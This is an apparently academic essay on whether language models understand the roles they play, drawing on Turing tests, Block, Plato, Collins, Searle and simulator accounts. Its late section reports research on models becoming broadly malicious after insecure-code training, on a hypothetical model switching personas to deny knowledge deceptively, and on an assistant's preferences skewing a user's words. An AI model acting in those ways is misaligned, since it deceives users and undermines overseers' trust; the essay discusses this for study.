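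Both points seem right, so the 73% is the joint result of the model and the instruction. The same is true whenever a model plays a role well after a user has described it in detail. A fairer way to test understanding would be to name the role without explaining how to play it, and see what the model works out.

The role in this experiment was also undemanding. A stranger chatting for five minutes has hardly any duties, and his mistakes harm no one. Jones said the models reproduced tone, directness, humour and fallibility, all of which belong to adaptability of form. He also said in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* that for the models the Turing test is a game about lying. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can behave acceptably to a lay judge who is actively suspicious, but weak evidence that it does so because it understands the role.

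### What else could explain the breadth

In 2011 IBM's Watson beat the two best human players at *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show with clues on almost any subject. A person who did that would have to be very widely read. But Watson had processed all of Wikipedia. Its designers had noticed in training that over 95% of correct responses were titles of Wikipedia articles, and they used that fact in its algorithms. IBM later marketed Watson for medicine, where its diagnoses were much less successful than customers had come to expect. Sterrett, who recounts the episode, still finds Watson's ability to decode difficult clues impressive. But a large part of its success on hundreds of topics came from a single fact about the quiz, which was no help in diagnosing patients.

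Block imagined an even more extreme case, a machine with no intelligence that could hold any conversation. Programmers take every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour and keep those that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. The number of such strings is enormous but finite. To make the replies convincing, the programmers give them a definite personality, such as that of Block's Aunt Bertha. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. After the interrogator's next message, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. It would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Playing more roles would not make it more intelligent, since the programmers could add strings for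 a pharmacist and a judge in the same way.

Some people defined intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block was attacking that definition, and one unintelligent machine with that capacity is enough to refute it. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols that mean nothing to him, is a better-known argument of a similar kind. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees with Block about the machine. He argues that its linguistic behaviour, not the way it processes information, shows that it lacks intelligence.

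An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that there might be $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation might need a hundred of them, which gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible.

That answer works against the definition but not against the versatility argument, which treats behaviour as evidence of understanding and not as understanding itself. In the same way, a doctor treats a high temperature as a sign of an infection and not as the infection itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* calls a position of this kind the inductive view and contrasts it with the behaviourist view that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think. The strength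 of the evidence depends on what is likely in the actual world, where no one can store $10^{1500}$ strings, so a long and sensible conversation with a real system is strong evidence that it isn't only looking up replies. Block himself accepts that people normally judge intelligence by what goes in and what comes out.

His other example is harder to dismiss, because anyone could carry it out. A man plays two chess grandmasters at once, with the black pieces against one and the white pieces against the other, and seems to be a genius because he copies each one's moves to the other board. Block argues that a performance misleads to the extent that it merely echoes someone else's intelligence. A language model learned from people who did understand their roles, so when it answers well as a doctor, the good sense may be a real doctor's. But Block thinks that a machine with general methods of learning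 and solving problems would show its own intelligence even if people built or taught it, just as a child's intelligence is her own and not her parents'.

He also describes a simpler machine, designed only to do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble. It would combine a modest store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. No language model works quite like that, but the serious alternative to understanding is a similar mixture of a lot of remembered text, a general skill at adapting form, and a partial grasp of the content. The case studies of Gemma and Claude found shallow and deep mechanisms side by side, which fits such a mixture. Understanding is the best explanation of versatility only when the tests include something the mixture would get wrong.

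### How much ten successes are worth

Probability theory gives a way to say how much a success should count. Let $U$ be the hypothesis that a system understands the roles it plays and $E$ some piece of evidence, such as an acceptable performance. Then

$$\frac{P(U \mid E)}{P(\text{not } U \mid E)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(E \mid U)}{P(E \mid \text{not } U)}.$$

The left side is the odds that the system understands, given the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the evidence. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the system understands divided by its probability if the system doesn't. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

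The following figures are made up. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a model understands its roles, a probability of 20%. She thinks a model that understands a role will give an acceptable performance 90% of the time, and one with only the form will do so 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio for one success is $0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5$. The model now succeeds in ten roles. If the successes are independent under each hypothesis, she can multiply the ratios:

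$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1.5^{10} \approx \tfrac{1}{4} \times 57.7 \approx 14.4.$$

Odds of 14.4 to 1 are a probability of about 94%, so ten rather weak pieces of evidence have made her nearly certain.

Now suppose that all ten successes have one common cause. A model without understanding has a 60% chance of having a general knack for sounding right, which makes it succeed in every role; otherwise it fails in every role. A model that understands has a 90% chance of succeeding in all ten. Ten successes then have the same likelihood ratio as one, 1.5, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1.5:4, a probability of about 27%. She would therefore be right to draw very different conclusions from identical transcripts, depending on whether the successes share a common cause.

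Most real cases probably lie in between. If the ten roles fell into three groups, each with its own common cause, the combined ratio would be $1.5^3$, or about 3.4, and the probability would be about 46%.

A language model's successes in different roles are likely to be closer to dependent than independent. Training on the same text taught it how doctors, judges, poets and grandmothers write, and rewarded the general skill of matching whoever is speaking. A model with only that skill will sound right as a judge for the same reason that it sounds right as a doctor. Once a tester has seen it do well in three or four roles, she should expect it to do well in the next whether or not it understands any of them. Post-training makes this worse by encouraging polite, careful answers that recommend seeing a professional, which are acceptable in many roles. The evaluator may also be a common cause,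 since a user who is easily impressed by confident prose will be impressed by it in every role.

Human versatility is more impressive than an AI system's, because someone who has worked competently as a surgeon, a judge and a pilot had to train for each job.

A defender of the argument could say that understanding may itself be the common cause. A model that had learned what people need from and owe to one another could apply that knowledge to any role. This is possible, and it would make ten successes likely. But the general knack for sounding right would make them almost as likely, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the successes barely favor understanding over the knack.

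Adding roles doesn't solve the problem. Multiplying a ratio of 1.5 across the 275 roles that Lu and colleagues gave their models would make the conclusion almost certain, and merely splitting "doctor" into twenty specialities would bring it even closer to certainty.

### Successes that count separately

The successes would be more independent if the tests removed the causes they share. The most obvious shared cause is recall, which tests can remove by using cases that aren't in the training text. Sterrett contrasts a test of intelligence with a test of knot-tying. Telling someone beforehand which knots she will have to tie, and letting her practise, does no harm, but anyone who handed out the answers to an intelligence test would have misunderstood its purpose. A language model may well have been given the answers, because its training text includes textbooks, past examination papers and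 discussions of both.

It is hard to guarantee that a case is new to a model, because developers seldom publish everything they trained it on, and a case can be new in its wording but familiar in kind. It helps to write cases after the model's training has ended, or to change a fact on which the answer depends, as in the variants of the morphine prescription. Even then, success on a new case rules out only recall. A model that is good at giving new problems the usual sort of answer could still succeed on several of them that way.

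Unusual combinations of roles are a more demanding test. Suppose a court interpreter realises halfway through a hearing that she saw the events in dispute. She has to translate faithfully and keep her own knowledge out of it, but she is now also a witness with information the court needs. She should stop, tell the judge and let someone else take over. A model that only matches form can easily combine the two vocabularies, and it might go on interpreting in formal English. The tester should therefore look at which duty the model puts first and ignore how well it blends the voices. This example may be too easy, because interpreters' codes of conduct deal with conflicts of interest. A combination that no code covers would be a better test.

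The third requirement is that the tester should be able to learn something from a failure. GPT-4o's 21% in the three-party experiment is very little evidence about what it understands, because an assistant's stiff manner would produce the same score whether or not it understood people. A failure is more informative in the made-up example above. There, a model that understands fails 10% of the time and one with only the form fails 40% of the time, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of $0.1 / 0.4$, or one quarter. Offsetting it takes more than three independent successes.

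Paired cases, such as the two patients with identical morphine prescriptions, can be even more informative, whether the model succeeds or fails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model with understanding handles both patients correctly 80% of the time and a model with only the form does so 10% of the time. A single success on the pair would raise the probability of understanding from 20% to 67%, whereas ten successes with a common cause raised it only to 27%. A failure would lower it from 20% to about 5%.

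The kind of mistake a model makes also matters. It may correctly explain why pharmacists query large doses and then misapply the rule. Researchers call this error a potemkin when the same explanation would have proved understanding in a human. If the model refuses the man with cancer, it was probably reacting to the number on the prescription. If it supplies both men, it may have treated the prescriber's word as final, and the tester would want to try it next on a prescriber who is obviously wrong.

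## Talking like a practitioner and knowing the practice

In Plato's *Ion*, Socrates questions Ion of Ephesus, a professional reciter of Homer who mistakes his skill at speaking in a role for knowledge of it. Ion thinks his art teaches him what each sort of person should say, whether man or woman, slave or free, ruler or subject. Socrates asks who knows better what the master of a ship should say in a storm, and Ion admits that a pilot does. He also concedes that a doctor knows better what to say to a patient, and a cowherd what to say to restless cattle. But he insists that he knows what a general should say to his troops. He infers from this that he knows generalship, and soon agrees that he is the best general in Greece.

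Socrates asks Ion why, in that case, he goes round reciting poems. Ion answers that Athens governs his city and would never appoint a foreigner. Socrates then names three foreigners it has appointed. At 541e he compares Ion to Proteus, the sea god who changed shape to avoid answering questions.

In Book X of the *Republic*, Plato turns the same complaint on Homer. Socrates wonders whether any poet was really a doctor or only an imitator of doctors' talk, and whom any poet ever cured (599b–c). He politely lets that question drop, then presses the parallel one about war and government. No city credits Homer with its laws, and no army won under his command. The argument in the two dialogues runs roughly like this:

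1. A person can speak as a practitioner would without knowing the practice.
2. So speaking that way doesn't show that he knows it.
3. Cures, victories and well-run cities would show it.

The first premise is plainly true of Ion, who recites lines someone else wrote. Homer composed his own lines, but he also chose which battles to describe, and no general could interrupt to ask him how to feed an army. If a real commander with mutinous troops had asked Ion what to tell them that evening, Ion would have needed to work out what the men feared and which promises the commander could keep. It is hard to see how he could do that well while knowing nothing about armies. The premise becomes less plausible as the questioner knows more and can ask more freely.

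The demand for results is too strict in one way, since someone who knows medicine well may never have had a patient to cure. Socrates defends the demand by assuming that anyone who could do the real thing wouldn't spend his life imitating it (599a–b). That assumption seems wrong, since some retired soldiers write novels about war.

### An outsider among physicists

To test Plato's premise, real practitioners would have to question a fluent outsider about whatever they like. The sociologist Harry Collins came close to running such a test on himself. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years among the physicists who build detectors for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as the merger of two dead stars. He ate and talked physics with them, and went to nearly all their conferences. He could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus.

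Collins calls the ability to do a field's work "contributory expertise" and fluency in its language without that ability "interactional expertise." In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) base the distinction on the "separation principle." A community needs both practice and talk to develop its way of seeing the world, because without tennis players there would be no language of tennis. But one person can learn to understand tennis from the talk alone, without being able to play. Collins and Evans think that managers of technical projects and reviewers of grant applications routinely depend on this kind of understanding.

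*An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes the first test. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and a second physicist and Collins each answered them by email. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one was from Collins, and tried to identify which. Seven could not tell, and two thought Collins's answers were the physicist's.

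The test was easier than one Ion would have faced from a real general. The organisers banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the candidate's doctorate, and edited out obvious signs of style. The judges could not ask follow-up questions. Collins and Evans acknowledge these restrictions and say that nobody has to pass such a test to have interactional expertise.

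Some years later Collins suspected his knowledge had faded, because he was going to about one meeting a year. A physicist at Cardiff wrote eight new questions. One asked whether a single detector could determine the direction and distance of a continuous signal. This time other people also answered, and markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32.

| Who answered | Average marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average marks from two social scientists outside the field |
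|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The physicists clearly distinguished Collins and their own colleagues from everyone else. The social scientists, who had no knowledge of the field, gave all four groups about the same marks and put Collins first. With so few people, a difference of a point or two means nothing, but the contrast between the physicists' marking and the social scientists' is large. It supports the suspicion that a lay user who finds a model's answer convincing has learned little about the answer. The results are also evidence against Plato's first premise when the judges are experts, because the astronomers were practising scientists who had sat through seminars on gravitational waves and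 still could not talk about them convincingly to specialists.

Collins also reviewed the answers he had marked wrongly. He had thought the physicists misunderstood why a future detector should go underground, but eventually found that his own knowledge was out of date. In his day, physicists worried that wind would change the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. Ten years later, they were more concerned about tiny ripples in the ground. Interactional expertise decays without contact with the people who do the work. A language model is in a similar position once its training ends, unless it can look things up.

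At its best, this expertise includes knowing what to ask. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project that was building detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a forty-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to the level LIGO needed, so only the extra length was still required. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the instrument. It hadn't, and the large detectors would need it. He then asked whether a different configuration could add its own noise. Barish agreed that it could, but thought this sort of noise was merely tedious to remove. Collins had got the general line of argument from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he still had to find the question that let him continue it.

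Collins and Evans go further with their strong interactional hypothesis, a conjecture that someone with only interactional expertise could in principle become so fluent that no test in language alone would tell her from a practitioner. They did not really believe it and looked for cases where it failed. In one series of experiments, people who had been blind from an early age pretended to be sighted, and sighted people pretended to be blind. The blind people did much better because they had spent their lives hearing sighted people talk, while few of the sighted people had spent much time with the blind.

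### What text carries and what it leaves out

Even if a person can learn to understand a practice from language, Collins thinks a language model cannot, because the language has to come from living in a community. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that models learn from written text, whereas experts form much of their knowledge in conversation before anybody writes it down.

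Collins and Thorne accept that models trained on text give sound answers where the written record has settled, and that they match or beat doctoral students at reviewing literature. But they think the record is thin at the start of a new idea, when only a few people are discussing it. One of their examples is an early type of gas laser. Scientists who built it from a circuit diagram put a heavy capacitor on the bench, which required a long lead that stopped the laser from working. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied the way it mounted the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept the lead short. They could get a working laser without understanding why the position mattered, and the explanation was added to the written instructions only later.

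A community also teaches its members whom to take seriously. Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. One called the paper professionally done, but they all decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper read to them like others by people who reject relativity. Collins and Thorne allow that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources, but they doubt physicists would trust a statistical measure of relevance, because it would also rule out every radical new idea.

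Collins and Thorne changed the Monty Hall problem to test what models do with a case nobody has written about. In the original, a game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for a car. The host opens another box, shows a goat and offers a swap. Swapping raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. Collins and Thorne gave this version to 20 models in April 2025, and all 20 advised the contestant to swap. All ten people whose answers they counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat, and one of them wrote that it was "about context."

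This result counts against the view that those models could see the other party's position, since the right advice depends on what the survivor wants. The evidence about humans is weaker, because Collins and Thorne had just explained the original puzzle to their respondents, who could reasonably suspect that the odd detail mattered. They also discarded four of fourteen replies, and some of the people who thought of the goat got the odds wrong. The models are now old, and Collins and Thorne predict that newer ones will do better once people have discussed the problem in writing.

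That prediction makes their explanation hard to test. When a model fails, Collins and Thorne conclude that it lacks understanding. When it later succeeds, they conclude that somebody has written down the answer or a developer has put it in. Only a success on a problem with no written history could count against them, and their own paper contains a possible one. In 2023, ChatGPT failed on a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass, so the contestant could see the car, but it later answered correctly. Collins then invented a version with solid doors, in which the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and he and Thorne admit that how it did so is a puzzle.

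The best reply to Collins draws on his own theory. If talk alone gave him an understanding of gravitational-wave physics, he presumably got it from the information in the talk, and a microphone or a shared archive could supply much of that information to a machine. The tests of his understanding were in writing. He and Thorne count emails between colleagues as a continuation of conversation, and they accept that a model could in principle pick up understanding from inside an expert community. They object that it would lack the structured apprenticeship a physicist has before she specialises. But that is a prediction about how well a particular way of learning would work, and only performance on new cases can settle it.

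Others locate tacit knowledge inside the system that has it. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. On his definition, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule is implicit in its structure and causally affects its behaviour. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Davies denied that neural networks could meet this definition. Even if Budding is right, the two sides partly mean different things by tacit knowledge. A network could contain the rule that pharmacists query unusual doses without knowing that, at a particular hospital, one consultant's unusual doses are always deliberate.

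Collins noticed that he lacked this local knowledge himself. When physicists first discussed a signal they had detected in September 2015, he kept 104 emails from two days. They came from 45 people, and he roughly knew 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known perhaps 40. He could follow the physics but often couldn't tell how seriously to take a message, because he didn't know who was cautious and who was always excited. A language model brought into a hospital's correspondence for one conversation has far less information about the senders than he had.

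### A machine for genres

Critics who deny that models understand their roles still have to explain why the output fits so well. The anthropologist Ilana Gershon (2023), in *Bullshit Genres*, gives the clearest explanation of how models adapt form. She proposes that people treat ChatGPT as a genre machine, one that reproduces genres and adjusts them to suit the situation. She counts as a genre any predictable form for organising how people present and pass on what they know, including court filings and complaints at a bus stop.

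A genre lets people deal with new situations. It has to be regular enough for everyone to recognise and open enough to fit new details. It also implies a kind of speaker. If a stranger at a bus stop asks why the buses are always late, a suitable answer sounds like it comes from someone who also puts up with the delays, and reciting the timetable would be odd. Gershon treats a role instruction such as "You are Voldemort" as a request for a kind of speaker, whom the user then asks to produce a particular genre.

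This is a simple explanation of versatility. A system that has learned how forms of writing vary with speakers and occasions can produce both wedding vows and a doctor's letter. On this account, its success with the vows is little evidence that it knows medicine. The account also implies that such a system should fail when the usual next move in a genre is wrong for the particular case, as raising the alarm over the cancer patient's morphine would be.

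But a genre includes content as well as style. Nobody can continue a doctor's letter well for long without making the drugs fit the diagnosis, so a machine that reproduced the genre perfectly would need to know a good deal of medicine. Gershon rules this out with the stronger claim that "no machine utterance is referential". When ChatGPT places Chicago in Illinois, she says, it reports a probability calculated from text and doesn't know what a city is. The network does calculate probabilities, but it doesn't follow that nothing in it represents Chicago. Her conclusion also needs an argument that form alone cannot yield meaning.

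### Whether form can yield meaning

John Searle introduced the Chinese room thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagines himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The rulebook is so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running a program does only what he does, so Searle concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding. Someone in the room could switch from giving a doctor's answers to giving a judge's without noticing that the role had changed.

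Defenders of the systems reply accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese. They say that the whole system, which includes him, the rulebook and the paper, may understand it, just as a person can understand English although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and that he would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders respond that his head would then contain a second system, whose understanding he might know nothing about. The systems reply seems to block Searle's inference, because what is true of a part need not be true of the whole, but it gives no reason to think that the whole does understand.

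Searle's argument also has little bearing on the five abilities that make up understanding a role. He stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so anyone who tested those abilities in written Chinese would find nothing missing. He asks whether something else is missing even when performance is perfect.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. They imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, though it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It gets by in small talk, and can send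 congratulations when the other islander reports that she has built a coconut catapult. Then a bear attacks, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail to help her, because it has no idea what the words refer to.

A current language model, given that message, can offer sensible advice about sticks and bears. Bender and Koller could reply that the model's training text is full of advice about bears, while the octopus had only two people's conversations. That may well be the explanation, but it weakens the analogy. It suggests the octopus fails for lack of varied text, but the argument was meant to show that no amount of text would be enough.

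One group of replies disputes the definition of meaning. On an inferential-role view, a word's meaning lies largely in its connections with other words and in what follows from using it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defend a version of this view for language models in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022). The view suits social roles particularly well, because nobody learns what a judge is just by having one pointed out. A judge may sentence a defendant, must hear both sides and cannot try her own brother, and a model can learn all of these connections from text. The view suits a doctor's vocabulary less well. Someone who knew everything that follows from "rash" but could not recognise one would have only part of the concept, and would lack the part a doctor needs first. A model that receives only text has to rely on the patient to recognise the rash and describe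 it.

Other replies cite what researchers have found inside networks. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and probes could read from its internal activity which pieces stood on which squares. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It tracked the state of a board that the text never described, and used that state to predict moves. Beckmann and Queloz count this kind of tracking as a level of understanding above having concepts and below finding a compact principle that connects the facts.

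Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue in *Large Language Models* that word prediction leads models to organise their input in ways the training objective doesn't specify, such as grouping words into phrases. They add that one can accept this without saying that models "really" understand.

Newer evidence is less encouraging. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and they implied different laws for different samples of solar systems. The network could predict orbits but had not learned the principle that would carry over to a new task. A doctor who recognises every textbook case but reasons badly about a new one has much the same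 problem.

The experiments show that a network trained only on sequences can sometimes represent the situation those sequences describe. How far this extends to a hospital ward is much less certain, because a list of Othello moves determines the position of every piece, whereas a patient's message leaves out most of what is wrong. Researchers therefore have to look for such a representation separately in each role.

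### What fluent talk can show

A text-only language model produces only language, so it is hard to separate its talk from its thought. Van Dijk and colleagues note that a person who has lost much of her language through brain damage may still compose music or solve logic puzzles, whereas a language model has no similar way to show thought without language. Some roles, though, consist largely of talk. An interpreter who translates a sentence correctly has done her job, so for her, fluency differs little from contributory expertise.

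Fluent talk is most useful for showing whether a system can apply a role's duties to new cases, provided that an expert asks the questions and they are new to the system. The physicists' questions to Collins came close to meeting these conditions. The physicists could distinguish him from people who had picked up the subject at seminars, which a panel of laymen could not do. Fluent talk can also show that a system understands a role's purpose, mainly when the stated purpose changes what the system decides about an unusual patient.

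A conversation can only partly show whether a model sees the other parties' positions. The model can show that it knows what a patient in pain usually fears, or that a survivor may want the goat. But to tell that a particular consultant is never careless, it would need a history that one conversation rarely contains.

Talk is direct evidence that someone can do a role's tasks only when those tasks are done in words or figures, such as working out a dose from a bottle's label. It cannot show that a doctor would notice what a patient fails to mention, which clinical trials of AI doctors test better. Talk is least informative about whether someone knows when to refuse, hand over or step out of the role, because anyone can say that she would decline to supply the morphine. Collins never had to stop an experiment or tell a colleague that a detector was unsafe, and a wrong answer would have lost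 him only a few marks.

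## Whether the model or the character would be the one that understands

The physicists who questioned Collins knew whose understanding they were testing. When someone asks a language model to act as a surgeon, it is less clear what is being tested. It could be the trained model, which uses one set of parameters for every user and every role, or the character, the surgeon who seems to be speaking. It could also be something that exists only in that conversation and depends on both the model and the user's messages. The ​claim "the system understands the surgeon's role" might be true of one of these but not another.

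A model playing a historical role can have information that the character lacks. If a user asks for a barber-surgeon from the year 1500 and describes a man with a fever, the character will probably offer to bleed him. The character doesn't know that bleeding will weaken the man, but the model very likely has that information, since the default assistant will explain it to anyone who asks. An examiner would fail the reply as medicine and pass it as role-taking behaviour, but couldn't tell from either mark what information the model has.

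### One character or many at once

Shanahan and colleagues offer two accounts of what happens when a model takes a role. In the simpler one, the system plays a single character, which its developers describe in a prompt that the user doesn't see. The network continues the dialogue as someone who fitted that description would. The user's messages then extend or overwrite the description, so a user can get the system to play a character its developers never intended.

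A model is more like a performer in improvised theatre than like the actor this picture suggests, who has studied the part beforehand. It does not commit to one character in advance. Each possible next token leads to a different continuation, perhaps with a different sort of person speaking. Shanahan and colleagues therefore also describe the model as holding a "superposition of simulacra", meaning a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far. Each new sentence rules some of them out.

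"Role play with large language models" uses the game of twenty questions as an example. A person who has thought of an object answers every question about that object. A model may just give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, then name something that fits them all when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have chosen one at the start. A model can avoid this by recording its choice in text the player doesn't see, such as private reasoning before it answers.

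A tester can try the same thing with a role. If a surgeon character says she trained in Leeds in one version of a reply and in Toronto in another, that isn't an error, because the conversation hadn't established where she trained. But if she recommends an operation in one version and advises against it in the other, and the case isn't borderline, the model had no settled judgment for her to express.

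Shanahan and colleagues use the language of role play partly to limit what people attribute to these systems. On their account, a character can have beliefs and aims in the way that Hamlet does, but the simulator (the base model together with the software that draws tokens from it) has none, "not even simulated versions". Their example is a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which names France as the champions. They hold that the model is playing an honest and knowledgeable person from 2018 who would believe this, and that it doesn't literally believe it itself.

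A tester can still tell kinds of falsehood apart by how the model behaves. When the model makes something up, its answers vary widely from one generation to the next, while a wrong fact stored in its parameters produces the same answer each time. A dishonest car dealer played by the model might also give any one buyer the same answer each time. But he has to lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age, so a tester who plays both buyers can catch him.

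These denials concern belief and intention. They don't settle whether a model understands a role, because understanding a role here consists of abilities. Shanahan and colleagues write that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all its characters. If some character can work out that 50 ml of liquid morphine contains ten times the usual dose, the model can do that calculation, whether we attribute it to the model or to the character. Their account is also about base models, and they say it is unclear whether it remains valid after further training, when the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down.

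### How much the assistant explains

Marks and colleagues think the distinction is still useful after post-training. In their persona selection model, the assistant is one of many characters the network can simulate. They are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to the network, but think it is sensible to attribute them to the assistant, much as a reader attributes them to a character in a story.

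Some of the best evidence from Marks and colleagues comes from training with unexpected side effects. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people, which has no obvious connection with code. Marks and colleagues explain that a malicious person might slip security holes into someone else's program, so the training makes a malicious assistant more probable. If that is right, the side effect should disappear when the users in the training examples ask for insecure code, because the assistant is then only doing as it was told. Researchers tried this, and the models did not become broadly malicious.

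Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as people. One Claude model that ran a vending machine promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Probably nobody trained it to do that, but it makes sense if the network builds the assistant out of human characters. There is also evidence inside the network. When researchers strengthen the internal features that are active when a model reads about secretive or sarcastic people, the assistant becomes secretive or sarcastic.

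All this is fairly good evidence that models represent which traits go together in a person, but weaker evidence that they understand roles. A model could learn that people who sabotage code tend to be malicious without learning what a programmer owes a client.

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the assistant accounts for everything the system does. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent, often drawn as a monster called a shoggoth, that wears the assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no aims of its own. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters and so serve an aim that none of them has. For example, developers might train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a liar. Or it could usually play Alice, who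 knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever somebody mentions those Olympics. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know, but the system would still have misled the user.

Marks and colleagues report two observations that support different conclusions. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued the request as though it were part of a computer file. That counts against a masked agent with its own goals, since the network showed no sign of any goal without the assistant. In another test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised one of the assistant's favourite tasks if a coin landed heads and one of its least favourite if it landed tails. The message broke off before the result, and the model completed it with "heads" 88% of the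 time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many variants of the test, the base model typically gave the two about equal odds. The assistant's preference had therefore affected the user's words. Marks and colleagues don't think these results settle how much of the system's agency lies in the assistant.

### What a novelist has to know

Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author, who has to model what her characters believe and want to write what they do next. A novelist who has never operated on anyone can write a convincing surgeon. She needs to know what surgeons are for, how one might speak to an anaesthetist and to a frightened husband, and when a proud surgeon ought to call for help but doesn't, but she needs to know much less about surgery itself. She can write that the surgeon found and clamped the bleeding vessel without knowing herself which vessel it was. If she wants the surgeon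 to be brilliant, she first decides what is wrong with the patient and then has the surgeon guess it from one small sign.

The novelist therefore needs much of three of the five abilities: grasping the role's purpose, seeing the other parties' positions and knowing the role's limits. She needs less of the other two because she can fake most of the surgeon's tasks and choose new cases she can handle.

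A language model has the same freedom when it writes a short story about a surgeon, so the story is weak evidence that the model understands surgery. It has much less freedom when it plays a surgeon in conversation, because the user supplies the patient and can ask which vessel is bleeding. The model can't work backwards from a diagnosis it has chosen. If it answers a series of such questions well, it gives stronger evidence of understanding surgery than the novelist did.

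Comparing the model to an author also shows why a character's mistakes are hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues imagine a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or she may have believed it herself. When assistants miscount the letter R in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues suspect that the network itself doesn't know the answer. If a surgeon character gives the wrong dose, the model may be portraying a bad surgeon convincingly, or this may be the best surgeon it can produce. Although an author can make a character as ignorant as she likes, the character can't reliably answer a reader's questions better than she could herself.

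### Quasi-beliefs

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute over whether a character in a story really believes anything by describing the things people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definition. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted, by a suitable scheme, as that of something with the belief. Interpretivism treats the same condition as enough for real belief, but Chalmers observes that most philosophers reject interpretivism, and his term doesn't depend on it. He also says that simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the apartment.

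Realising a role means actually having the states that go with it, and the definition narrows the gap between this and playing the role. An actor who plays a surgeon doesn't realise the role, and his behaviour elsewhere shows this, because he wouldn't respond as a surgeon would if someone collapsed next to him on a train. But quasi-beliefs depend only on behaviour, so a system that acted like a surgeon everywhere would have all of a surgeon's quasi-beliefs, and in that limited sense would realise the role. A model that plays a pharmacist realises the role more fully if it still checks the dose when the customer is impatient, when the prescriber is eminent, and when the conversation returns from another topic. As with quasi-beliefs, a tester can look for the five abilities in behaviour, but they demand far more than a vacuum cleaner can do.

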